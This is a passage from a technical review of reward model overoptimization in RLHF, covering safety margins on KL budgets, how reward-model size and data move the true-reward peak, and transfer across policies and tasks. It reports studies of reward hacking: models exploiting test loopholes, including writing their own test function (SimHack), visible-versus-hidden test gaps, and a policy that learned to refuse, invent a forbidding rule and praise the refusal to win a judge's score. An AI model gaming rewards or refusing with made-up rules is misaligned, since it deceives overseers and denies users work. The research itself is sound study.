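A developer can at least check whether an estimate is stable by refitting the curve to different parts of the data. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits a curve to the share of problems a model has solved as training proceeds. Refitting without the last 30% of the data lowered the predicted ceiling by only 1.6%. The same check can expose a wrong formula. In the example above, if the log d curve is the true one, the log(1 + d) formula places the peak at 4.8 when matched to the data at d = 1 and d = 3, but at about 6.3 when matched at d = 2 and d = 5. An estimate that keeps moving as data come in shouldn't be trusted yet, and even a stable one can miss a sharp turn beyond the range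 of the data.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* leaves out the earliest points because they can have a disproportionate effect on the coefficients. Excluding them also avoids the region near the reference policy, where the reinforcement learning formula fails.

### How large a safety margin?

A developer need not stop short of the estimated peak just because the coefficients are noisy. Both formulas are linear in α and β, so the expected true reward at any distance is what the formula gives for the average α and β. If the formula is right and the estimates are unbiased, stopping at the estimated peak gives the highest true reward on average. Overshooting loses a larger share of the gain than undershooting, but it happens when the peak is lower than expected and there is less gain to lose.

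Stopping short of the estimated peak is better for a developer who cares about the share of the achievable gain, or who wants to avoid bad outcomes more than to collect good ones. Suppose that under the reinforcement learning formula the true d* is equally likely to be half or twice the estimate. Stopping at the estimate keeps 61% of the achievable gain if the true d* is half the estimate and 85% if it is twice the estimate, for an average of 73%. Stopping at two-thirds of the estimate keeps 95% and 70%, for an average of 82%.

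A better reason for a margin is that several of the likely errors would put the real peak before the estimated one. These include mistakes that the gold model shares with the proxy and manipulation of the reward model by a more capable policy. The standard errors of α and β don't account for either.

Uncertainty about the formula itself also favors caution, at least in the example with the two logarithms. A developer who stops at the peak of the log(1 + d) curve keeps 93% of the gain if log d is right. A developer who stops at the peak of the log d curve keeps 85% if log(1 + d) is right.

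Under the reinforcement learning formula, stopping at 70% of the estimated d* loses only 5% of the gain if the estimate is exactly right. If the true peak is at half the estimated distance, the same margin raises the share of the gain kept from 61% to 93%. About 70 to 80% of the estimated distance therefore seems a sensible default for reinforcement learning, with the lower end for estimates based entirely on data from before the peak. These percentages apply to d and correspond to about half to two-thirds of the estimated KL. A developer who takes 30% off the KL instead stops only 16% closer to the reference policy.

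A margin of this size would not be enough if true reward turned sharply downward at, say, a fifth of the estimated distance. The developer would have to measure true reward during optimization to notice the drop.

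## How the reward model's size and training data move the peak

An estimate of α and β applies to one reward model. Developers often replace a reward model with a larger one or train it on more comparisons, and either change alters the proxy's errors and may move the peak. If the peak moved predictably, a developer could update an old estimate instead of measuring true reward again.

### Larger reward models

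Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons and fitted their formulas to each one. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed roughly logarithmically with proxy size, so each doubling changed them by about the same amount. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy, and only β fell as the proxies grew, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a gain in robustness. With larger proxies, true reward declined less and peaked further from the reference policy.

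Because α/β is in an exponent, even a small fall in β moves the reinforcement learning peak a long way. In the earlier example with α = 3 and β = 1, a larger reward model that lowers β by 10% moves the peak from d = 7.4 (55 nats) to d = 10.3 (106 nats). The KL divergence at the peak nearly doubles, but the peak gain rises by only about a quarter. A developer who switches to the larger reward model but keeps the old stopping point will stop far short of the new peak in KL divergence, but will lose only a modest amount of true reward.

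These trends can't continue forever. If β fell by the same amount with every doubling, it would eventually reach zero, and the formula would have no peak. The experiment doesn't show where the trend changes.

Later work agrees that size helps but doesn't measure how the peak moves with size. Raychev and colleagues found that among judges that gave only a verdict, larger ones trained better story-writing policies, even when the judge was larger than the 4-billion-parameter policy. For judges that wrote out their reasoning, the effect of size was less regular. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, programming and science questions. The larger one improved policies trained with PPO, but by much less than it improved best-of-n.

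### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, and larger reward models generally improved faster. But the trends in α and β as data increased were "not as cleanly described" as those for reward model size, and the team offered no formula for them.

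The threshold of 2,000 comparisons reflected too little data rather than too few training steps. Training reward models on the same 2,000 comparisons four times over left the gold score unchanged and lowered the loss on held-out comparisons only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and raised the gold score substantially.

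Surprisingly, larger reward models didn't pass the threshold much earlier than small ones. This contradicted other internal OpenAI results, and the researchers warned that it might be peculiar to their setup.

They also hypothesized that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, however each model reached that loss. If so, a developer could tell from an ordinary held-out test whether a change in size or data had affected robustness. The evidence, which they call weak, comes from gold scores at n = 1,000 and doesn't show that the peaks coincide. Raychev and colleagues' finding that training with more accurate judges often produced worse policies also counts against relying on such tests.

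The number of comparisons is also a crude measure of training data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that for most of the four datasets it examines, which range from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, more data didn't improve the reward model's accuracy on most tasks. About 10,000 examples, or a tenth of the dataset, could be enough, and the composition of the data may matter more than its size. Hou and colleagues found that adding new prompts helped more than adding responses to the same prompts.

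### A rule that ties the KL budget to the amount of data

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias nevertheless propose a rule based only on the number of comparisons, M. They advise developers to let the KL budget K, the largest divergence they allow, grow with the logarithm of M.

The argument uses a simplified selection problem. Each of a large number of possible responses has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each response is admissible with probability p. The reference policy picks an admissible response without using any information about rewards, so its average true reward is μ. An informed policy also has the results of M comparisons between pairs of responses. The pairs are chosen in advance, without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt.

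Aouad and colleagues proved that the informed policy's average gain over μ is at most

σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof sets two separate limits. The first comes from the distance. A standard inequality links the averages of a quantity under two distributions to the KL divergence between them. Here it implies that for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is the σ√2 · d limit mentioned earlier.

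The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The policy therefore can't do better than to pick the best admissible response among those that appear in the comparisons, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The calculation has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K:

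gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

and the smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The 1 inside the logarithm covers the option of ignoring the comparisons, which gains nothing.

Both limits hold, so the lower one applies. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference policy can't raise the ceiling on true reward, which is why the advice is to set K at roughly log(pM). If every response is admissible for every prompt (p = 1), the two limits meet at 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and at 13.3 nats for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises that point by only 6.2 nats, and doubling the data raises it by 0.7.

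A developer can't calculate the budget from this formula, because nobody knows p. p represents how well comparisons made on some prompts carry over to others, and with p = 0.01 the limits for 300,000 comparisons meet at 8.7 nats instead of 13.3. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget the developer has already measured.

Because an upper bound doesn't show that any policy can reach it, Aouad and colleagues also constructed a case with a guaranteed gain. They took about √(2M) responses and compared every pair, which uses at most M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. A policy that picks the highest-ranked admissible response then gains about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) if K is large enough. If the labels are noisy, ranking the responses by the share of comparisons they win works nearly as well once there are enough responses.

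For large M, the two bounds on the gain differ by a factor of at most about √2, which the researchers reasonably call tight, but they lead to very different choices of n. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, so the upper bound suggests that n should grow in proportion to M, and the lower bound suggests the square root of M. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper bound gives about 1.6 million samples per prompt and the lower bound about 2,100.

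### How well the experiments support the rule

Aouad and colleagues tested whether the peak depends on M as predicted, using their 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts and increased M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same outputs by their proxy scores to approximate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

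They then fitted a + b√(log M) to the peak gold rewards of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. The formula accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation across three proxy sizes, both optimization methods, and clean and noisy labels. Of the noisy labels, 33.6% differed from the clean ones. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, formulas in which the peak reward grows with M or √M accounted for only 57% and 80% of the variation.

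This is good evidence that returns to more comparisons diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a + b log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation and the square root for 99.2%, and with noisy labels a + b log M fitted slightly better. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because, if they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. With clean labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin.

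The bigger problem is that the advice is about the peak's position, but the fits describe its height. Under Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, the height equals αd*/2. If α stayed constant as data were added, a height proportional to √(log M) would mean that d* was also proportional to √(log M), and the KL divergence at the peak to log M. But α varied with the amount of data in their experiments, so more comparisons could raise the peak mainly by making reward rise faster at first, with little change in the peak's position.

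Each peak is recorded with its n as well as its height, so two readings of the theory can be tested directly. As M increases 500-fold, the n at the peak should increase 500-fold under one reading and about 22-fold under the other. The cap of 8,192 samples, or 8 nats, would limit the test, because a peak beyond it would appear as a maximum at the edge of the range.

True reward also has no peak in the selection model. The proxy reward there is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, so optimizing it further never lowers true reward on average, though the gains level off. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization, but they base this warning on experiments such as Gao and colleagues', not on their own theorem.

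The theory also doesn't describe how the reward models in the experiment learned. It assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. Every response in the experiment appeared in only one comparison. If rewards were independent, the winner of each pair would on average be 0.56σ better than the mean response, and adding more pairs wouldn't help a policy exceed that. The test prompts were also new, so none of the responses to them had appeared in a comparison. All of the measured gain therefore came from the reward models' ability to generalize, which the theory represents with a single number, p. The good fit is an empirical regularity that the theory suggested, and it may not hold for reward models that generalize differently.

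On the four prompts the team examined, the gold scores weren't normally distributed either. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work.

For best-of-n, how fast n should grow with the number of comparisons, M, is an open question, but the answer may matter little in practice. Suppose true reward peaks at 6 nats, and the developer then collects ten times as many comparisons. If n should grow in proportion to M, the new peak is at 8.3 nats. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, a developer who stays at 6 nats still gets 98% of the gain available at the new peak. If n should grow with √M, the loss is under 1%. A developer who adds data can therefore keep the old stopping point and lose little. Reducing the data is riskier. With a tenth of the comparisons, the peak could move down to 3.7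 nats, and staying at 6 would lose about 7%.

### Can a benchmark replace the curve?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for a quick test of a reward model that could predict overoptimization, which would let developers do without scaling trends. They ran best-of-n on 500 mathematics problems, with n up to 1,024, using 14 publicly available reward models. Because the answers can be checked, they used accuracy as the true reward. They also repeated the analysis with a strong reward model as the judge.

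They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to both the proxy reward and the true reward. They then defined the degree of overoptimization, γ, as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true reward curve. A γ of zero means the curves coincide. Measuring γ for one reward model took more than 500,000 model runs, so they tried 16 tests that need less compute. In each, the reward model has to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that the test scores account for, across two policies and both definitions of true reward.

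| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without preference training | 0.01–0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.60–0.82 |
| Three restylings of one GPT-4o solution | Three restylings of one GPT-4o solution | 0.32–0.41 |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 0.84–0.94 |

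The first row copies the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and its scores were almost useless for predicting γ. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and skipped steps, while the GPT-4 answers tended to be much longer, so a reward model could tell them apart without judging the mathematics. The third row follows RM-Bench, a later benchmark, and the last row gives credit only when the reward model scores every correct solution above every incorrect one.

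A developer could use the best of these tests to discard reward models that are easy to overoptimize. They couldn't use it to decide where to stop optimizing, because γ measures the gap between the curves, not the position of the peak. For example, normally distributed noise in the proxy raises γ but doesn't create a peak.

The tests that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting training results. Kim and colleagues report that one test had an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for performance after PPO, while another test had an r² of more than 0.83 for performance after PPO. They call this a small case of Goodhart's law and advise against designing benchmarks solely to match γ. The likely reason is that γ comes from best-of-n, which depends on picking the single best answer, whereas PPO depends on useful scores across many answers.

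### Retraining the reward model during optimization

Developers can also replace the reward model during optimization with one trained on fresh comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for k equal stages, the total gain is highest when every stage runs to d*, so the peak moves from d* to k · d* and becomes k times as high. With α = 3 and β = 1, three stages would move the peak from 55 nats to about 490 and triple the gain in true reward.

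Both assumptions behind the formula are strong. For α and β to stay constant, the third reward model must improve answers as easily as the first, even though answer quality has a limit. For distances to add, every stage must push the policy in the same direction. If the stages changed unrelated features of the outputs, their squared distances would add instead, and three stages of 7.4 would end at a total distance of 12.8 rather than 22.

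Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeatedly retraining the reward model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 410 million, and their proxies 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

Retraining helped, but far less than the formula would allow. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. However, most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained under every variant. In every round, the range of proxy scores also drifted away from the range of gold scores at high KL, although the averages partly hid this drift.

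The most reliable approach was to pool the comparisons from all rounds and restart from the reference policy each time. Restarting keeps distance from accumulating across rounds, so the gains came from a better reward model. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes when it adds distances, did worst. Those policies passed the peak early and never recovered, and their average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

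The formula predicts the full gain only if each stage stops at its own peak, but Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the same number of steps, so their experiment isn't quite a fair test of it. They did show that overshooting in one round can spoil the later ones, so a developer who plans to continue from the current policy has more reason to stop early than one who plans to restart.

Pooling also gave the later reward models up to four times as much data, which would help even without fresh outputs. Wolf and colleagues partly separated the two effects by training each new reward model on only the latest comparisons and restarting the policy. The fourth round was still much better than the first. Fresh comparisons therefore help even with the same amount of data, and pooling helps further.

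In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) retrained far more often. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy and used a much larger reward model to simulate human choices. In one version they retrained the proxy and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, and in another they updated both after every 64. Both versions outperformed training on a fixed reward model.

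Even with continuous updating, the performance of earlier algorithms collapsed after some number of batches. Going back to a saved policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the team's fix, which added a small positive constant to the training signal. Without the constant, training encourages one answer in a pair exactly as strongly as it discourages the other. Because the fix changes how the policy learns but not the reward model, at least part of the collapse probably came from unstable training rather than exploitation of the proxy.

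The best version also chose which pairs of answers to compare, favoring those on which its reward model was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a policy trained with a fixed reward model on 200,000. Aouad and colleagues' rule would give the policy with more data a KL budget 2.3 nats larger, even though the two performed equally well. Their theorem assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover Asghari and colleagues' method, and developers who collect comparisons this way have no equivalent rule.

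## Whether the peak transfers across policy sizes, training methods and tasks

A developer who has found the peak for one policy will eventually want to train a larger policy, switch training methods or move to a new task. If the peak stayed in the same place, the developer could find it once on a small policy and reuse that location.

### Larger and smaller policies

Three experiments varied the size of the policy, and at first sight their results conflict.

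Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policy sizes, although the researchers had thought a larger policy might exploit the reward model sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less before the peak, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as the smaller policy's. The researchers suggest that optimizing against a reward model may work like Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior, so that a larger policy only provides a better prior. They tested only two sizes, too few to establish a trend.

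Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that size mattered a great deal. They studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes the e^(r/β) rule for the best policy under a KL penalty, reads it backwards, and treats β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] as the reward that the policy implies. It then minimizes the usual reward model loss:

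loss = −E[ log σ(z) ], with z = β log[ π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ]

where y₁ is the preferred output. Two variants replace −log σ(z) with another function of z: IPO uses (z − 1)² and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z). In all three, a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each loss. The true reward was the policy's win rate, the share of 256 held-out posts on which GPT-4 preferred its summary to the one in the dataset. The smallest model moved much further in KL than the others at the same β, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. Runs that allowed a large KL divergence typically did best after only 25% of one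 pass through the data. That figure is rough, because each run had only a few checkpoints and a win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that true reward declines less with a larger reward model, even when the policy stays the same. That alone could produce the pattern in the DPO results, so they contradict the earlier results less directly than they seem to.

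Raychev and colleagues used a separate judge to train story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to the judge's choices between newly written stories. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the recorded run of about 460 steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With a judge that gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies had their highest ratings at steps 420 and 450, so close to the end of the run that their real peaks may come later.

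| Experiment | Policy parameters | Source of the proxy reward | Effect of a larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion | The same reward model for both | Peak at almost the same KL |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 1 to 6.9 billion | The policy itself | Less overoptimization |
| Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judge | 0.6 to 8 billion | The same judge for all | Peak after fewer steps |
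| Raychev and colleagues, verdict-only judge | 0.6 to 8 billion | The same judge for all | Higher ratings, no clear early peak |

The results in the first and third rows could both be true, because one locates the peak in KL and the other in training steps. The peaks would coincide in KL if the 8-billion-parameter policy moved away from the reference policy about two and a half times as fast as the 4-billion-parameter one. That seems a strong assumption, since the larger policy in Gao and colleagues' runs had moved less far after the same number of steps.

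The surviving KL records can't answer this question. They have no checkpoint labels, the original analysis smoothed at least some of them, and some values are negative, which a true KL divergence can't be. Raychev and colleagues therefore decline to derive a safe KL limit from them. The researchers also have only one run per setting, and the ratings are noisy. One policy's gold rating dropped from 577 to 501 between steps 450 and 460, while another's rose from 414 to 542. A difference of 190 steps between two peaks is probably more than noise, but confirming that would require repeat runs.

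Other evidence on size is just as mixed. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained the same three sizes of Pythia model with reinforcement learning, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied outputs. The middle-sized model overoptimized severely at KL values that did no obvious harm to the smallest and largest models. They conclude that KL budgets are "inherently model-dependent." If so, a developer couldn't set a model's KL budget by interpolating between measurements from a smaller and a larger one. But they ran each setting only once, and they acknowledge that chance may partly explain why the middle size did worst.

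Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that policy size had almost no effect on how much reward hacking increased during training. Their proxy reward came from a language model that judged which items on a checklist an answer satisfied, and a panel of three stronger models checked those judgments. Early in training on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected about 39% of the items for which the policy had newly gained credit. By the end of training, this share had risen by about 25 percentage points at all three policy sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies exploit a fixed proxy about as much as smaller ones do.

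### Predicting a large policy from a small one

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tested whether small runs can predict larger ones. They trained models on programming problems with known loopholes. In one environment, the model could write the function that tested its code. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers used the loophole.

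A simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model tracks the probabilities that the model will respond to each problem with a correct answer, a hack or anything else. At each simulated step, it draws some answers, computes which of them training would reinforce, and adjusts the probabilities on every problem to match. To predict a run of a 4-billion-parameter model, the simulator needs only a sample of that model's answers from before training.

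Across eight such recipes, the simulator's prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the target recipe were less accurate, differing from the median of five further runs by 23.5%. Repeat runs of the same recipe can thus differ considerably, and a peak measured in one run may not hold for the next.

This result is encouraging, but it has two limits. The small and large runs drew on the same pool of problems, so the test covers transfer between sizes but not between tasks. The test also concerns the onset of hacking rather than the peak in true reward. The share of correct answers could start to fall well before half of all answers are hacks, or it could keep rising for a while as hacks replace answers that were wrong anyway.

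The model of how training proceeds carried over, but the step number didn't, because the onset of hacking moved with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem. A higher rate of hacking before training didn't reliably mean an earlier onset, so a developer can't replace the simulation with a quick check of the untrained model.

Small policies that never find the exploit show no overoptimization from which to extrapolate to larger ones. In one coding environment described in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size. It was substantial at 7 billion parameters and greater at 14 billion. *SpecBench* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in coding agents, where the gap between scores on tests the agents can see and scores on hidden tests was larger for less capable models.

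### Steps, KL, n and proxy score

Whether a peak transfers depends partly on whether its position is measured in KL divergence or training steps. Suppose two policies both peak at 25 nats, or d = 5, but d grows by 0.02 per training step for one and by 0.04 for the other, so they peak at steps 250 and 125. A limit of 25 nats would suit both. A limit of 250 steps, taken from the slower policy, would let the faster one reach d = 10, twice its peak distance, where it keeps only 61% of the peak gain under the reinforcement learning formula.

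The peak's location transfers least well when measured in training steps, because the learning rate and batch size both change how far a policy moves in one step. For best-of-n, the KL formula depends only on n, so a peak that transfers in KL also transfers in n, unless the policy gives one output a high probability. In that case, the formula overstates the KL.

Proxy-score thresholds transfer poorly even between policies that share a reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger policy gained less gold reward before its peak, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both policies, so the larger one must also have gained less proxy reward. Stopping it at the proxy gain where the smaller policy peaked would have taken it past its own peak.

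KL has a different weakness because it adds up over the tokens of an output. A policy that shifts by an average of 0.1 nats per token moves 4 nats on a 40-token summary and 50 nats on a 500-token answer. It is therefore unclear how a KL limit found on summaries applies to essays. The same problem can arise within a single run if optimization makes answers longer.

The KL value at which the peak appears also depends on the direction of the divergence. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the usual divergence, averaged over the optimized policy's outputs, and against an estimate of the reverse divergence, averaged over the reference policy's outputs. Win rates rose and fell on both plots, but values in the two directions aren't interchangeable. For best-of-n, the reverse divergence is n − 1 − log n, which is 94 nats at n = 100, compared with 3.6 nats in the usual direction.

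The choice of axis can also change the estimated peak by affecting which curve a developer fits. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), to the win rates of their directly trained policies. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. These results support using d rather than KL as the axis, but they don't show which formula in d is right.

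As with log d and log(1 + d), the choice matters mainly when the data stop short of the peak. Suppose true reward follows d(3 − log d), which peaks at 55 nats, and a developer knows it only at d = 3 and d = 5. A quadratic in d through those points and the origin peaks at 27 nats, and a quadratic in KL through the same points peaks at 19 nats.

### Other ways of training on preferences

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning peak at very different KL values, and methods that look much more alike also differ. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, DPO and SLiC performed similarly, but IPO generally stayed at a lower KL for the same β and was less prone to overoptimization. A β that stops DPO near its peak could stop IPO well short of its peak.

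Direct training has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so it is not obvious why true reward should peak at all. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave most of the policy's behavior undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. If the reference policy gives those two answers equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The loss is the same whether the policy splits all its probability between them or puts nearly all of it on the third answer, which nobody has judged.

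In a small artificial problem with a single comparison, the team found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data. For language models of a given size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on comparisons predicted win rates well, so a developer can't locate the peak from these training statistics.

The effect of β may reverse when the policy trains on fresh comparisons. In the experiments on fixed data, a small β led to an early peak and a decline. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β in their online version, using a verdict-only judge. The peak gold rating rose from under 400 at β = 0.1 to more than 1,100 at β = 0.002, the smallest value tested, although not every reduction in β raised it. A developer who chose a large β based on the fixed-data results would have missed most of the available gain. Fresh comparisons may help because the judge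 keeps assessing what the policy currently writes. But these runs lasted only 260 steps, and the gold rating might have declined in longer runs too.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

The choice of judge can matter as much as the training algorithm. Policies trained with Raychev and colleagues' verdict-only judges were usually better than those trained with their more accurate reasoning judges, and this advantage grew with the size of the policy. The table shows how far ahead the verdict-only judge's policy was at its peak when both judges had 4 billion parameters. A lead of 135 points means the gold judge should prefer that policy's story about 69% of the time, and a lead of 302 points means about 85%.

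| Policy parameters | Lead of the verdict-only judge (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

A developer who compared the two judges on the smallest policy would have seen no clear difference, or might have picked the reasoning judge. That choice would have led to substantially worse results on the largest policy. The intervals are based only on the stored comparisons between stories and leave out variation between training runs, so the trend is less certain than it appears in the table.

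Even within one judge's training, accuracy did not reliably predict which version would train the better policy. The team saved a reasoning judge at several stages. It agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of test pairs at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the policy trained with the step-250 version was better.

These results all depend on the gold judge, which may favor the verdict-only judges. The gold judge is also a verdict-only model from the same family, and Raychev and colleagues suggest it may share preferences with them that are unrelated to good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories written at the verdict-only policy's peak began with the same line. Readers would presumably tire of this repetition long before the gold rating peaked.

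Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite ranking in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps, and their gold judge had 120 billion parameters. With judges that gave only a score, every policy's gold score had fallen badly by the end, though larger judges generally delayed the decline and raised the peak. With reasoning judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score kept rising.

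The conflict most likely arises from how the judges learned to reason. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning alone. When Liu and colleagues did the same, gold reward declined as it had with the score-only judges. On ordinary test answers, the 8-billion-parameter version of this judge had an agreement score of 86.0 with the gold judge, against 89.3 for the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning. This gap was too small to predict the difference in training. It remains unexplained why the verdict-only judges performed well in story writing. The reason may be the task, or that training stopped at 460 steps.

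The rising gold score in Liu and colleagues' experiment was also misleading. It climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The team read the outputs of one of the policies and found that it had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores, and the team could not fix this by changing the judge's instructions. Any reader would have seen that true reward had collapsed, but a developer who trusted the gold judge would have concluded that this combination of judge and policy had no peak.

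### From one task to another

Overoptimization occurs on many tasks. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained a different model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Because they changed the model and the data together, we can't tell from this result how either one moves the peak.

Attempts to extend the findings to other tasks have mostly been inconclusive. Çağatan and Akgün tried to include the same conversations in their study but couldn't reproduce the standard DPO results, and reported only on summaries. Raychev and colleagues also trained a policy on general instructions, but they used untrained judges and a different gold judge, and say the experiment doesn't establish whether their main result transfers.

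Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and on science questions, with identical settings and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In medicine, the share of new credit that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. The grader was already worse at science before training, when it wrongly credited 19.8% of the checklist items, compared with 10.3% in medicine. Changing the task therefore changes the quality of the proxy, even when the grader is the same model.

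A peak found on one task should therefore be most useful on another where the proxy is about as accurate and the answers are about as long. This is a reasonable guess, but none of these experiments tested it by applying one task's stopping point to another and measuring how much true reward was lost.

The peak may also depend on the size of the task. In *SpecBench*, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew with the length of the program the agent had to write. A stopping point found on short programs could therefore be too late for long ones.

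The peak also depends on how the developer defines quality within a task. On HealthBench, a benchmark that scores medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When the policy was trained with a more accurate grader, its score was still rising at the last checkpoint. But the panel of stronger models, judging without a checklist, preferred the original model to that checkpoint on 78.4% of prompts. After training, the answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

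### Single prompts

Every peak so far comes from an average over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. Gao and colleagues give the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example. The table shows which answer best-of-n selected as n increased.

| n | Selected answer, in short | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
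| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer, a sponge, appears at n = 10 samples, where a person would put the peak. Gold reward then falls, recovers and ends at its highest value at n = 30,000, because the gold model scores a description of a pothole above the correct answer.

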